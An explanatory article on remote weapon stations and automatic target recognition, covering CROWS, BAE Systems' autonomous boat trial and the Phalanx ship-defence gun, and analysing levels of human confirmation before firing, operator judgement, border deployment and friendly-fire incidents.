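# Remote weapon stations, automatic target recognition and the question of firing without human confirmation

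## What a remote weapon station is and who decides when it fires

A remote weapon station is a gun on a powered mount with cameras, which an operator away from the weapon aims and fires using a screen. Armies fit them to the roofs of armoured vehicles, navies fit them to ships and patrol boats, and a few states have put them on fixed posts along borders. Their first purpose was to protect gunners, who stand with head and chest above the armour when they use an ordinary roof gun. According to Gizmodo's *The M153 CROWS*, the US military wanted a mount that would reduce casualties among these gunners.

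When motors turn the gun and the operator fires it through a computer, software can take over parts of the gunner's work. On most modern stations, it calculates where the gun must point. On some, it also finds objects in the camera picture and sorts them into classes such as drone, vehicle or person, which engineers call automatic target recognition. The operator may then only have to give a single approval, and manufacturers have built some guns that can fire without one. Governments, lawyers and soldiers disagree about whether such a gun may fire before a human has confirmed the target.

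### The parts and what each contributes

One example is the US Army's standard station, the Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station (CROWS), from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. *XM153 CROWS Integration*, a briefing held by the US defence industry association NDIA, lists its components. A cradle on the roof holds the gun, while one drive swings it sideways and another raises and lowers it. A magazine feeds the ammunition, and a remote charger cocks the weapon so nobody has to reach out and pull a handle. The gun is an ordinary infantry weapon: a light or medium machine gun, the .50-calibre (12.7 mm) M2 heavy machine gun, or a 40 mm grenade launcher.

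Chris Mulvihill, writing in European Security & Defence, treats Kongsberg's Protector RS4 as the typical station on today's market. He reports that it turns at 90 degrees a second, so it can face backwards in about two seconds, and raises the gun at 70 degrees a second. With the M2 machine gun, it carries one standard box of 100 rounds. The station is meant to keep the soldier behind armour, but he has to come out to reload it.

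Three sensors usually sit beside the gun. *Equipment Piece of the Week* (2012), a US Army description of CROWS, lists a daytime video camera, a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder. The video camera magnifies the scene. The thermal camera forms its picture from heat, so a person stands out at night. The rangefinder measures distance by timing a pulse of light to the target and back. Naval stations carry similar sensors. According to Janes, the Seahawk, a British station from MSI-Defence Systems, has a thermal imager, a low-light television camera and a laser rangefinder.

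Stabilisation keeps the gun steady while the vehicle pitches and rolls. Sensors measure the movement and the drives cancel it. PEO Soldier (2006), the US Army office that buys soldiers' equipment, described a mount with two stabilised axes, and Kongsberg's *PROTECTOR CROWS* (2026) advertises four. On the 2006 version, the soldier could already view a target independently of the gun's elevation. This helps at long range, where the barrel has to point above the target to allow for the bullet's drop while the camera stays on the target.

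Fire control means the sensors and software that work out where the gun must point to hit a target. A ballistic computer calculates how far the bullet will drop over the measured distance. If the target is moving, the computer also calculates the lead, which is how far ahead of the target the gun must point. For a truck crossing at 10 metres a second and a bullet that takes one second to arrive, the lead is 10 metres. Current stations make these calculations automatically, correct for a vehicle parked on a slope, and keep the sight on a moving target once the operator has locked on to it.

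The operator's side consists of a display, a control grip and a processor. On CROWS, Shephard Media's *Kongsberg receives $94 million order for CROWS remote weapon stations* reports, a single person works all of it from a seat inside the armour, though Kongsberg also offers operation from a control room or by wireless link to a robot vehicle. The wiring deserves a moment's attention. In the layout that Kongsberg (2003) presented, a cable connects the control grip to a fire control unit, and two more connect that unit to the weapon station. No cable joins the grip to the gun. A trigger press is therefore a signal that passes through a computer, and in principle software there can withhold the signal or send one when nobody has pressed. (Soldiers can still work the gun by hand in an emergency.)

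The operator is protected by armour but has a poorer view of the surroundings, including in peacekeeping, where telling people apart is hardest. Gizmodo mentions a narrow, detached line of sight and fewer sounds. Mulvihill thinks an uncrewed station can almost never fully reproduce what a soldier sees by looking out of a hatch, which is often quicker than switching between cameras. He adds that armies may prefer crewed turrets for peacekeeping because crews regularly deal with civilians.

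### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one attack on one target, and it has seven steps. First, a person or machine detects an object, such as a warm shape at the edge of a field. The second step is to classify the object, which means saying what kind of thing it is, such as a person carrying a rifle. The third is to identify it, which means establishing that this particular person is hostile and that the soldiers may lawfully attack him. The fourth is to decide whether to shoot at all, since a shouted warning or another minute's wait may be enough. The gun then aims and fires. Finally, the crew assess whether the rounds hit and whether the target still poses a threat or has been wounded or given up.

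An engineer can automate any of these steps and leave the others to a person. The CROWS of 2012 could scan a programmed sector by itself, calculate lead and follow a target, while the soldier judged what the target was. It also had programmable no-fire zones, which automate a small part of the decision to fire, since they can prevent a shot but never cause one. Recognition software can also work without a gun. BAE Systems' *Nautomate*, a brochure for a control system that steers uncrewed boats, describes machine vision that helps avoid collisions by detecting nearby traffic and navigation marks and sorting them into 14 primary categories, including sailing boats, passenger ships and naval vessels.

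Arguments about "autonomous guns" often confuse automated aiming with automated identification, which raises different questions. Aiming is a problem in geometry and ballistics, so a test crew can measure its accuracy by firing at a target on a range and measuring the misses. The crew learns almost nothing about identification from this test, because everyone present already knows that the target is a target. Being good at one task doesn't make a machine good at the other. A gun that aims well will hit a misidentified person as reliably as an intended target, and that person will have less warning because fewer shots miss.

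Better aiming means fewer stray bullets among bystanders. It also allows a crew that trusts its gun at long range to let an approaching stranger come nearer before deciding whether to fire. That benefit depends on the crew choosing to wait. If they fire from further away because they can, they also have to identify the target from further away, when it takes up fewer pixels on the screen.

### Why classification falls short of identification

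In a hypothetical example, a vehicle with a remote weapon station stands behind the barrier at a checkpoint on a country road. One evening, three people come into view at different times, each 400 metres away. The first is a farmer walking out of an orchard with a rifle on his shoulder, which he carries against thieves or wild dogs. The second is an enemy soldier coming down the road to surrender, his weapon still slung across his back. The third is a member of a friendly patrol returning by an unexpected route. Even if the recognition software works perfectly and correctly labels all three "person with rifle", shooting any of them would be a terrible mistake.

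The missing information differs from case to case. For the farmer, it is his purpose, and the clues are local habit, the season and the way he carries the weapon. A classifier that could recognise uniforms would rule him out but still identify the surrendering soldier as a target, because the soldier does belong to the enemy, even though surrendering has changed his legal status. For the friendly patrol, the decisive fact may not be in the image at all, but in a radio message or a patrol schedule held by another officer.

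Engineers can narrow the gap. Software could learn to recognise raised hands, and friendly troops could carry transponders. But each remedy covers only its own case, and fails when a surrendering soldier has one arm in a sling or the transponder battery is flat. A human operator sees the same poor picture and makes mistakes too, but she can find out more. She can call the patrol on the radio, use a loudspeaker, ask the sergeant who has manned the road for a month, or wait.

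The size of the gap between classifying a target and identifying it also depends on the target. An incoming shell has no civilian equivalent, so classifying it comes very close to identifying it. People with rifles are at the other extreme. The law of war's duty of distinction, which is to attack only combatants and military objectives, requires more than classification, above all when the targets are people.

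### Five levels at the same checkpoint

The way the army has set up the gun determines how much the operator knows about the farmer and how late she can still prevent it from firing at him.

With manual aiming, the gunner notices the farmer on the screen, turns the gun with the control grip, estimates distance and lead by eye, and presses the trigger. She knows about him only from what she sees, what she hears on the radio and the day's orders. The gun does not move or fire unless she acts, and she can end a burst by releasing the trigger. The drawback is that accuracy depends on her marksmanship, and shots that miss the farmer can hit people behind him.

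Assisted aiming adds the rangefinder, the ballistic computer and the tracker. The operator picks out the farmer, and the gun stays on him as he walks. She knows as much about him as before, perhaps more, because she no longer has to steer the gun and can spend that time looking. She still pulls the trigger, but she has to check that the tracker has not switched to somebody who crossed in front of him.

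When human confirmation is required, the software finds the farmer, labels him, turns the gun towards him and puts a proposal on the screen, but the gun fires only if the operator approves. This arrangement, in which software proposes and a person decides, is usually called aided target recognition. The operator can prevent the shot by doing nothing. But the farmer is already labelled as a candidate target before she has formed her own view, and how much she knows depends on how long she looks before pressing. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence should have raised doubt, which researchers call automation bias.

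Under human veto, the gun will fire after, say, five seconds unless the operator presses stop. She has only those five seconds to judge the target, and if all three men with rifles appeared together, she would have less than two seconds for each. She can still stop the shot if she is watching, understands the picture and reacts in time. If she has turned to answer the radio, the gun will kill the farmer, whereas under human confirmation it would not fire. A broken data link has the same result unless the designers made the gun hold its fire when contact drops.

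In automatic fire without supervision, an officer switches the station on at dusk, sets its sector and the class of target, and leaves. He knows the general situation at that hour, perhaps that headquarters has sent out no patrol and has told civilians to keep away from the orchard, but he does not know that a farmer is there. If the station fires on the farmer, the officer can switch it off when he hears the shots and prevent the next engagement, but his only control over this one was the limits he set beforehand. Such limits might be adequate on ground that really is empty of civilians, but they would not be at a checkpoint, which exists to deal with civilians.

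Other vocabularies divide the same range differently. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says academics describe a human as "in the loop", which corresponds to human confirmation, or "on the loop", which corresponds to human veto, while the Pentagon has its own categories. The academic phrases can be ambiguous because people apply them to single steps as well as to whole weapons. In BAE Systems' company booklet *Innovators*, an engineer hopes to move a warship's combat management system from in the loop to on the loop. He is talking about sorting sensor contacts, but a reader could easily think he means the missiles.

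An observer cannot always tell from the hardware how much control the operator has. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission on its own. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. A software setting or a standing order separates the two arrangements, and a commander under pressure can change either much faster than an army can replace a gun.

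### A boat that aimed for itself

A live-firing trial by the British arms company BAE Systems shows the split between identifying and aiming in practice. Naval Today reported on the trial, and BAE Systems describes it in its own *Innovators*. Engineers installed the Nautomate control system on a P38, a 14-metre intercept craft from the Omani builder Der'a that can reach 60 knots, and added a Seahawk station with a .50-calibre machine gun. In one scenario the boat patrolled an area, found a simulated threat vessel and pursued it, and in the other it fired the gun.

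The coxswain identified the target as a threat and gave permission to fire. The station then had authority, in the project leader's words, "to fire at will – on only that agreed target", and software aimed and fired. BAE Systems claims that the system hit from about one kilometre, while a highly trained former Royal Marine operating the same station manually had to close to about 500 metres before he made direct hits. The company also claims that the software used significantly less ammunition, at speed and in challenging seas.

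The claim is plausible, since stabilisation and fast calculation should keep a gun on target from a bouncing boat better than a person with a joystick can. To hit the same target from twice the distance, a gunner needs roughly half the angular error. But the evidence is thin. The comparison rests on one marine, and neither account gives the number of runs, the rounds fired, the size of the target or the state of the sea. It is also unclear how much of the automatic aiming he had to do without. The figures concern only aiming, and the trial did not test whether a person or a machine could tell an attacker from a fishing party at one kilometre. BAE Systems writes that the boat was "autonomously identifying" its simulated threat in the patrol scenario, but in a scripted exercise that can mean little more than finding the vessel the organisers had sent out.

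On the scale of the checkpoint, the trial falls between assisted aiming and human confirmation. The coxswain chose the target himself, as with assisted aiming, but approved the engagement once instead of holding the trigger. This goes a step beyond an earlier boat, which BAE Systems said in 2019 could navigate by itself while an operator made the final decision on engagement and targeting. Nautomate's own scale runs from level 0, for a crewed boat without automation, to level 4, for missions without human oversight. It grades only the running of the boat, so a level 4 boat could carry a gun that somebody aims by hand.

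Permission to fire "at will" makes it unclear how the last step, assessment, would work. A crew under fire may stop their engine or raise their hands a few seconds after the coxswain gives permission. The Nautomate brochure lists an operator emergency stop among the control system's safety features but doesn't connect it to the gun. Neither account of the trial explains how the coxswain would withdraw permission.

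## CROWS, the American remote gun mount

American soldiers have used CROWS, the US Army's standard remote weapon station, for more than twenty years, whereas BAE Systems' boat has had one published live-firing trial. An operator still selects every target and fires every burst, so we can learn little from CROWS about machines that choose targets, but a fair amount about how moving from a vehicle's roof to a screen affects a gunner's judgement.

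### Gunners on the roof

In August 2005 a bomb went off under the driver's side of a Humvee, the US Army's light truck, and set fire to the spare fuel cans on the back. Sergeant Jennifer Scott, a reservist, was manning the gun on top, and an object hit her hand. Stars and Stripes' *Seat sling high among gunners’ complaints* (2005) recounts her story in a report on casualties among Humvee gunners in Iraq, some of whom also blamed the sling they sat in. The U.S. Army's *Weapon system moves Reserve gunners to the safety of the backseat* lists gunfire and rollovers as further dangers. A sergeant in Iraq told Bailey (2005), in *CROWS keeps gunners out of harms way*, that the main purpose of CROWS was "to get the gunner out of the turret where he is exposed".

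An exposed gunner was also a weak point for everyone else in the vehicle. StrategyPage's *Curing Turret Gunner Disease* (2009) explains that the enemy could knock him out early in a firefight and take away much of the vehicle's firepower. CROWS lets the gunner fire the exposed gun from inside the vehicle. It is hard to tell how many lives this has saved, partly because the Army also gave ordinary roof gunners better shields.

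### From four stations to 18,000

The first model, the M101, came from Recon Optical of Illinois. *CROWS keep gunners out of sight* (Bishop, 2005) described it as a variation on the remote-controlled guns already on heavier vehicles such as the Abrams tank. The Army had planned to introduce it in 2006 but sent four to Iraq early. StrategyPage (2004) reported that these ran for six weeks without a failure and that the troops didn't want to give them up, though four guns over six weeks is a small sample. The Army wanted more than industry could build, and for a while it could get only 15 a month. In 2005 one large base in Iraq had nine, at nearly $200,000 each, according to StrategyPage's *CROWS Arrive in Iraq to Keep Gunners Out of Sight*. The Army had about 1,000 in service at the end of 2006 and over 5,000 by September 2009.

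Meanwhile Kongsberg was supplying a similar station, the M151 Protector, for the Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle. The company won the Army's next CROWS competition with a modified M151, which became the M153, or CROWS II. Defense Industry Daily's *A Videogame With Real Guns* lists the contracts. The August 2007 agreement was worth $1 billion over five years and covered up to 6,500 stations. Recon Optical protested, and the congressional auditor rejected the protest in December 2007. The Army raised the limit to 10,349 stations in December 2009, citing "unusual and compelling urgency", and to 11,690 in February 2011. In 2012 Kongsberg beat a rival team to win another agreement, worth up to $970 million, for about 3,000 new stations and the overhaul of 6,000 existing ones. Another $498.3 million for production and support followed in 2018.

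In October 2022 Kongsberg announced a new five-year contract worth $1.498 billion and said it had delivered more than 18,000 stations to US forces. Its current product page, *CROWS*, gives a rounded version of that figure. The 2022 figure includes both the M151 and the M153, and it counts stations delivered rather than stations in use. The Army is still finding new vehicles for the mount. *U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground tests CROWS integration into M109A7 Paladin* (Schauer, 2026) describes tests of a low-profile version on a self-propelled howitzer.

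### What the M153 does by itself

The automatic functions the M153 had by 2012 do work that the gunner would otherwise do by eye, by hand or from memory.

Automatic aiming depends on proper boresighting, in which soldiers line up the camera's line of sight with the barrel and the computer stores that position. The computer then calculates how far to shift the gun from the stored position for the measured range and the type of ammunition. In *CROWS Stabilization and Accuracy for today's Warfighter*, a briefing from Kongsberg, Barbour warns that soldiers have to repeat the procedure whenever they fit a new gun or connect a new fire control unit. Barrel heat and wear also affect accuracy.

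Automatic lead points the gun ahead of a moving target on the assumption that the target will keep moving as before. If a truck driver brakes just after the shot, the bullets pass in front of him.

With target tracking, the operator doesn't have to steer the gun. She marks an object in the video image, the software searches each new frame for the same pattern, and the drives turn the gun to follow it. Tracking doesn't require identifying the object, so the software can follow a tractor as well as an armoured car.

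In sector scanning, the station sweeps back and forth between two directions the crew has set, so the operator can watch the picture without working the joystick. She still has to spot anything in it herself. The crew can also store the directions of particular places, such as a gate or a bridge, and return to them quickly.

No-fire zones are ranges of direction in which the system won't fire. A crew might set one to cover its own radio aerial or a neighbouring guard post. No-traverse zones are stricter, because the gun won't even turn into them. Neither type of zone follows a person, so a friendly soldier who walks out of one loses its protection. A zone defined relative to the vehicle also turns with the vehicle. The Army added lessons on setting these zones correctly to its 2012 training course, evidently because it found that crews needed them.

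None of these functions can identify an enemy. The tracker needs somebody to select an object, the lead calculation needs a target, and the zones consist only of angles. Without an operator, the station could keep sweeping its sector, but it could not pick out something to shoot. That is the practical reason the operator selects the target and fires. Replacing her would require at least automatic target recognition. The Department of War's *Army Armaments Center Develops New Counter-UAS Capability* describes even the anti-drone software that the Army tested on a CROWS in April 2026 as an improvement in fire control.

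### What the operator gains and loses

The best public evidence comes from a trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, in October and November 2009. The Army compared a military police unit using CROWS with a platoon of roof gunners behind the Objective Gunner Protection Kit, the improved shield. *CROWS*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), reports that the remote mount was more accurate at long range from a moving vehicle and protected its operators better. But the operators struggled to detect people close to the vehicle and to keep track of their surroundings. They were also slower to work out where enemy fire was coming from, because they lacked "the visual and auditory cues necessary to stay in the firefight".

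The cameras account for much of this. According to DOT&E, the day camera covers 47 degrees and the thermal camera only 10. At 50 metres, the day picture is about 43 metres wide and the thermal picture about 9. An operator would need 36 thermal pictures side by side to see all round the vehicle at night, while a roof gunner can look around by turning his head. The testers recommended wider fields of view.

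DOT&E still rated the station operationally effective. Its published summary gives no hit rates or detection times, so the size of the gains and losses remains unclear. The Army also planned, ran and evaluated the trial itself, while the programme was too small for DOT&E oversight. DOT&E sent observers and later judged the trial adequate. In 2012 it used the results in a report to Congress, before the Army bought the programme's final 1,212 stations.

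Soldiers' accounts agree with the test. According to StrategyPage's *Is There Anything This Turret Can't Do* (2011), some missed being able to hear and smell their surroundings, but most adapted and gained night vision and zoom. To replace some of the lost hearing, the Army ordered gunshot detectors in December 2008 for 50 Humvees with CROWS, with sensors at the four corners of each vehicle to locate the source of a shot. These detectors can help with gunfire, but they don't pick up a shout in the street or the silence of a market that has emptied before an attack.

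CROWS operators lose some of their protection when they reload, because they have to leave the armour to do it. With its large ammunition box, CROWS carries 400 rounds for the heavy machine gun, enough for about 48 seconds of continuous fire at roughly 500 rounds a minute, so the gun may well need reloading in the middle of a fight. A roof gunner also reloads under fire, but doesn't have to leave the armour first.

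A remote gun can also fail in ways an ordinary one can't. In 2018 the Army tested a CROWS with an added Javelin anti-tank missile on Strykers in Germany. DOT&E's *Stryker CROWS-J* reports that platoons accomplished 14 of 16 missions and that five of six live missiles hit. It also reports that crews using training ammunition had a significant number of software failures and had to reboot the station during missions, and that a team playing the adversary degraded some of its functions. A further test in 2021 included a rarer check on whether crews could tell threatening vehicles from friendly ones through the improved sights. DOT&E's *Stryker Family of Vehicles (FoV)* mentions shortfalls but leaves the identification results to a restricted edition, so the public doesn't know how often crews identified vehicles correctly. Inside Defense reported that the system had fallen short and that DOT&E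 wanted a failure review board.

The training is short. The Department of War's *Airmen Launch Remotely Operated Weapon Station Course in Turkey* describes a 2026 course for American airmen that consisted of four days in the classroom followed by live firing. In *84th Ordnance Company Soldiers send rounds down range during CROWS training* (Ziercher, 2026), a sergeant said after a January 2026 exercise in South Korea that the system wasn't hard to operate, but that all its components made it hard to become familiar with. Both accounts concern operating the gun and hitting targets on a range, where operators don't have to identify who the target is.

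### Whether protection makes a gunner more careful

A gunner whose chest is above the armour may die if he waits too long, which gives him a reason to shoot at someone who may not be a threat. An operator inside the vehicle can let the person come closer, zoom in and ask someone else. The armour gives him a lot of time if the stranger has a rifle, but much less if the stranger is driving a car packed with explosives, since a blast that wrecks the vehicle will kill him too. A frightened civilian driving towards the vehicle also sees a gun barrel but no soldier waving at him to stop.

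Specialist Zachary Cline, an infantryman on his first combat tour, was operating a CROWS in Afghanistan when the Taliban ambushed his unit. He moved the cross hairs onto what looked like a legitimate target and paused. His commander, in the front seat, could see the same picture on a second screen that the unit had connected with a simple cable. They concluded there was no threat, and the commander ordered him not to fire. Cline said he would probably have made the same decision alone, but might not have. The story appears in Mobility Engineering Technology's *CROWS Second Screen Boosts Situational Awareness For Vehicle Crews*.

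This is one incident, and the unit that supplied it was campaigning for second screens in every vehicle, but it does show that a protected gunner can hold his fire in the middle of an ambush. Part of the credit seems to belong to the commander, who could watch the gunner's video from another seat. This is a real advantage of remote guns, since nobody else can share a roof gunner's view. Cline overstated it when he claimed that the commander could confirm a target "with absolute certainty", because both men were looking through the same camera and a misleading picture would have misled both. The commander brought more experience, and perhaps something he had heard on the radio, but he had no separate view of the target. Cline also said that the extra screen shortened the time between identifying a target and engaging it, so it would make other shots faster.

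The published findings from the Fort Carson trial cover accuracy, detection and protection. They do not compare how often the two groups fired at people they should not have, so they do not help decide the matter.

### Whether a screen makes killing easier

The opposite worry is that a person on a screen seems less real. The Army itself invited comparison with video games by having developers add a CROWS module to *America's Army*, a game it used for recruitment and preparation. Defense Industry Daily expected the game to cut training time. That is plausible for joystick skills, but the game's effect on a player's readiness to shoot at people is a separate question.

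*It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), a release from CSUN, describes an experiment on the effect of remoteness by Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at the university. He gave participants the chance to kill ladybirds with a machine. The machine was fake and no insects died, but the participants believed it was real. Those in the same room as the insects tried to kill fewer than those who operated the machine remotely. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that, among the remote participants, it made no significant difference whether they thought the machine was in another room or in another state. Rutchick and his colleagues concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance.

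If that is right, the few feet between a CROWS operator and the gun could matter as much as a drone pilot's thousands of miles. But generalising from ladybirds to people is a large step, as Pacific Standard also points out. Ladybirds also can't shoot back, so the participants had no fear for their own lives, and that fear is what the armour is supposed to reduce. A CROWS operator is also less remote than Rutchick's remote participants in one respect, because he is on the same street as the people he is watching and has to drive home through it.

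A drone pilot quoted in Mind Matters' *Will killer drones make killing easier?* (2018) rejects the phrase "Play Station mentality". He says flying a drone felt very much like flying a fast jet, and that his mind was in the aircraft. This is one pilot's account of himself, and people are not good judges of what makes them less restrained. He had also flown combat aircraft before he flew drones, whereas a CROWS gunner may have only a year or two in the Army.

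Moving the gunner inside reduces his danger, which should make waiting easier, but it also cuts him off from sounds and from most of the scene, which may make the people in it less vivid. The camera's zoom has the opposite effect. The 27-power camera in Cline's vehicle should make a man 400 metres away look about as large as he would to the naked eye at 15 metres, close enough to see what he is holding and perhaps his expression. A roof gunner without binoculars would see a small upright shape. The published evidence is too thin to show which of these effects is strongest, and this may well differ between a night ambush and a quiet checkpoint. Armies have more control over whether anybody uses the extra time, through orders, training and a second person at a screen.

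### Watching the southern border

Since 2025 American soldiers have also used CROWS to watch civilians. The US military set up a joint task force for the border with Mexico in March of that year, and its members could patrol along the border from 25 March under new authorities, according to U.S. Northern Command's *DoD Support to U.S. Border Security*. In August, *DOD systems bolster border security operations* (Atlas, 2025) reported that soldiers were using CROWS on Strykers strictly for detection and monitoring, and a lieutenant told Atlas that the systems had no weapons mounted. Soldiers could use the station's stabilised camera, which has zoom and night vision, to guide border agents to people on foot.

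The deployment continued into 2026. A photograph from 22 May shows Sergeant Raul Nunez of the 104th Military Police Battalion at a CROWS screen in Texas, looking for "suspected illegal aliens" trying to cross the border. It appears in *The 104th Military Police Battalion protects the U.S. southern border* (2026), a page on DVIDS, the US military's media service. It is unclear from the caption whether this station carried a gun, and Atlas's account doesn't settle the point because it concerns other units nine months earlier.

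Through a thermal camera, a migrant, a rancher looking for a stray cow and a border agent out of uniform all appear as warm upright shapes. Mistaking one for another leads to an unnecessary drive into the desert if the station is only a camera, but it could kill someone if the mount carries a loaded machine gun. Even if no one fires, a soldier whose camera and gun turn together has to swing a machine gun towards a family wading across the river to get a better look at them.

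The rules for firing are also different from those in Iraq or Afghanistan. Soldiers in a war may attack enemy fighters because of who they are, but soldiers at the border may not shoot people for crossing illegally. The Oregon Military Department's *Response to Questions asked during the Informational Hearing* (2025) gives the standing rules for soldiers supporting the Department of Homeland Security. They allow force only as a last resort, and deadly force only when lesser means have failed or are not reasonably available. In most cases, deadly force also requires that somebody face an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Soldiers are to give warnings when circumstances permit, but may not fire warning shots. A remote machine gun fits these rules badly because its operator can only watch a person or fire at him, unless the Army adds something like a dazzling laser. An operator far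 enough away to need the zoom will also seldom be the one in imminent danger.

Oregon's document concerns National Guard soldiers, and it is not certain that every unit on the border follows identical rules. TribLive reported that soldiers patrolling near Nogales had the right to use deadly force if attacked, under standing military rules. The government has also turned strips of border land into military areas. A presidential memorandum directs troops there to follow rules prescribed by the Secretary of Defense, as Lawfare explains. Dan Maurer, a retired Army lawyer, thought it unclear how much force troops could use against people who trespass in these areas, according to WBHM's *Trump expands military use at the southern border. Are there legal limits?*

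## Phalanx, a gun permitted to fire by itself

Phalanx, a ship-defence gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980, can detect a target by radar and fire on it without a person selecting it, whereas a CROWS operator has to pick out every target. Phalanx also differs from an ordinary remote weapon station because, against missiles, it aims by radar and no gunner steers it from a screen. But it is the longest-standing case of a gun that armed forces allow to fire without human approval of the engagement, so it is the obvious precedent for anyone who wants to allow other guns to do so.

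The weapon is a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon below a white dome that houses its radars. According to *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024), a brochure from the gun's maker, General Dynamics, the weapon weighs 6,169 kg and fires 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute. Its magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds at the higher rate. A US Department of Defense fact sheet dates the operational tests at sea to 1977 and the start of production to 1978, with orders for 23 American and 14 foreign systems.

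### From radar echo to ceasefire

The search radar measures the direction, distance, height, speed and course of every contact around the ship. A computer then discards any contact that is moving away. If a contact is approaching but not heading straight for the ship, the computer works out whether it could still turn and hit. It also discards contacts below a minimum speed or above a maximum, and the crew can adjust both limits within a fixed range. A contact that passes these tests is a fast object that could reach the ship. The tests classify contacts only by movement, so the identity of a contact has to be established some other way.

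The mount then swings towards the contact, and at about eight kilometres a second radar with a much narrower view takes over. It follows the target until the calculated chance of a hit is high enough to fire, at roughly one nautical mile (1.85 km). While the gun fires 75 rounds a second, the radar tracks both the outgoing rounds and the target, and the computer adjusts the aim to bring the two together, much as a machine-gunner corrects his aim by watching his tracer bullets. The computer also assesses whether the target is still a threat and stops firing if it isn't.

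General Dynamics claims that no other close-in gun in service can do all this completely autonomously. The US Navy makes the same claim in its fact file in nearly the same words, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

### How a crew holds or releases it

Sailors control the gun from a panel in the ship's combat information centre, where the crew follow radar contacts, or from a second panel near the mount. The US Navy's *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), a training course for sailors who run such systems, describes two main modes. In automatic mode, the program selects the threat, engages it and determines when it is dead. In manual mode, the computer does everything up to the shot, then displays a recommendation to fire and waits for the operator to fire.

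Manual mode is therefore a form of human confirmation. Automatic mode with a sailor at the panel is formally a human veto, because she can use an override to break off an engagement. If nobody is watching the panel, the mode is automatic fire without supervision.

The veto is less useful against faster missiles. A missile flying just below the speed of sound, at about 300 metres a second, takes some 27 seconds to cover the last eight kilometres, and about 20 of those pass before the gun opens fire. An operator who already knows that the contact is a friendly aircraft has time to stop the gun, but one who doesn't is unlikely to find out in 20 seconds. In manual mode, if the operator hesitates for three seconds after the system recommends firing, the missile comes 900 metres closer, about half the remaining distance. A missile flying twice as fast would almost reach the ship in those three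 seconds.

### The version on land

The US Army used the gun on land to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* dates the first two guns to May 2005. The land version, called Centurion, also uses other sensors. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* explains that when these detect a shell, a fire-control system warns soldiers with alarms, predicts the shell's path, ranks the targets and directs the gun's own sensors toward them. It is unclear how far Army crews let the gun fire by itself.

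On land, rounds that miss a mortar shell can fall on a town, a danger that hardly matters in the open ocean. The Army therefore chose ammunition that destroys itself in the air, which NavWeaps attributes to concern about civilian and friendly casualties. The maker said in 2008 that the guns had defeated 105 attacks, most of them mortar attacks. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't show how many shells got through.

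### Why navies accepted automatic fire

The best reason to let Phalanx fire by itself is how little time is left when it is needed. Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships* outlines the layers of defence around an American fleet in 1991. The fleet would first try to destroy an attacking aircraft with missiles at 40 to 60 miles, before it could launch. Large guns could fire at an incoming missile from 8 to 13 miles, and under two miles the crew would use jamming and chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that may draw the missile away. Phalanx came last, at one mile. By the time it fires, the other defences have failed or had no chance to work, and the ship may be lost if nothing is done for a few seconds.

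A mistake is also less serious when the target is a missile or mortar shell. Nobody is inside it and it cannot surrender, so destroying it wrongly only wastes ammunition, unless the rounds hit someone beyond it.

Few harmless objects move like an attacking missile. Fishing boats and gulls are far too slow. Airliners are fast enough, but they fly high and their courses rarely lead to a warship. Designers could therefore use crude tests of speed and course and still exclude almost everything a ship ordinarily meets.

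The crew can also hold fire when the tests are not good enough, for instance while their own aircraft are returning. But this can leave the ship undefended. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently without knowing that the ship was American. The crew expected no attack, and their Phalanx was on standby. Both missiles hit and 37 sailors died. After the Stark, navies will be reluctant to leave the gun off. Current US policy reflects the same reasoning, since it exempts supervised defences of crewed ships and bases against such attacks from the special review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

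The case is weaker for aircraft, which Phalanx was also built to engage. An aircraft has people in it, and a friendly pilot flying low towards the ship can produce much the same radar measurements as an enemy. Patriot missile batteries made fatal errors of this kind in 2003.

The current version, Block 1B, added helicopters, drones and small fast boats to the list of targets, and an infrared camera to the system. *Last line of defense*, a page by RTX, which now makes the system, describes control stations where operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it. So the makers gave operators a picture when the targets came to include slower craft that might be carrying anybody. This suggests that speed and course were no longer enough to identify a target, though it doesn't prove that every navy requires operators to look.

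### When Phalanx hit the wrong thing

Two people died in exercises off the American east coast. In February 1983 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Antrim worked as intended and destroyed a target drone at close range, but the wreckage bounced off the sea and struck the ship, killing a civilian instructor. On 11 October 1989, about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia, the Phalanx on the cargo ship USS El Paso hit a drone and fired at it again as it fell. Rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing the navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor. The gun's program failed at the assessment step, because it treated falling wreckage as a continuing threat, but the people who planned the exercise had also let a crewed ship sail within reach of the gun.

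Phalanx's best-known wartime error happened on 25 February 1991, while the battleship USS Missouri was shelling an Iraqi-held island off Kuwait. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* gives the official account. Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile, which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down. During the engagement the Missouri launched chaff, and the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles away and in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit his ship. One went through a thin bulkhead and an empty guest cabin, and there were no casualties.

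TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* puts the burst later, after the Gloucester had left. In this version, another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, warned of a missile after seeing smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. The Missouri launched chaff, but there was no missile. The two accounts agree that the Jarrett's gun was on automatic and fired at chaff.

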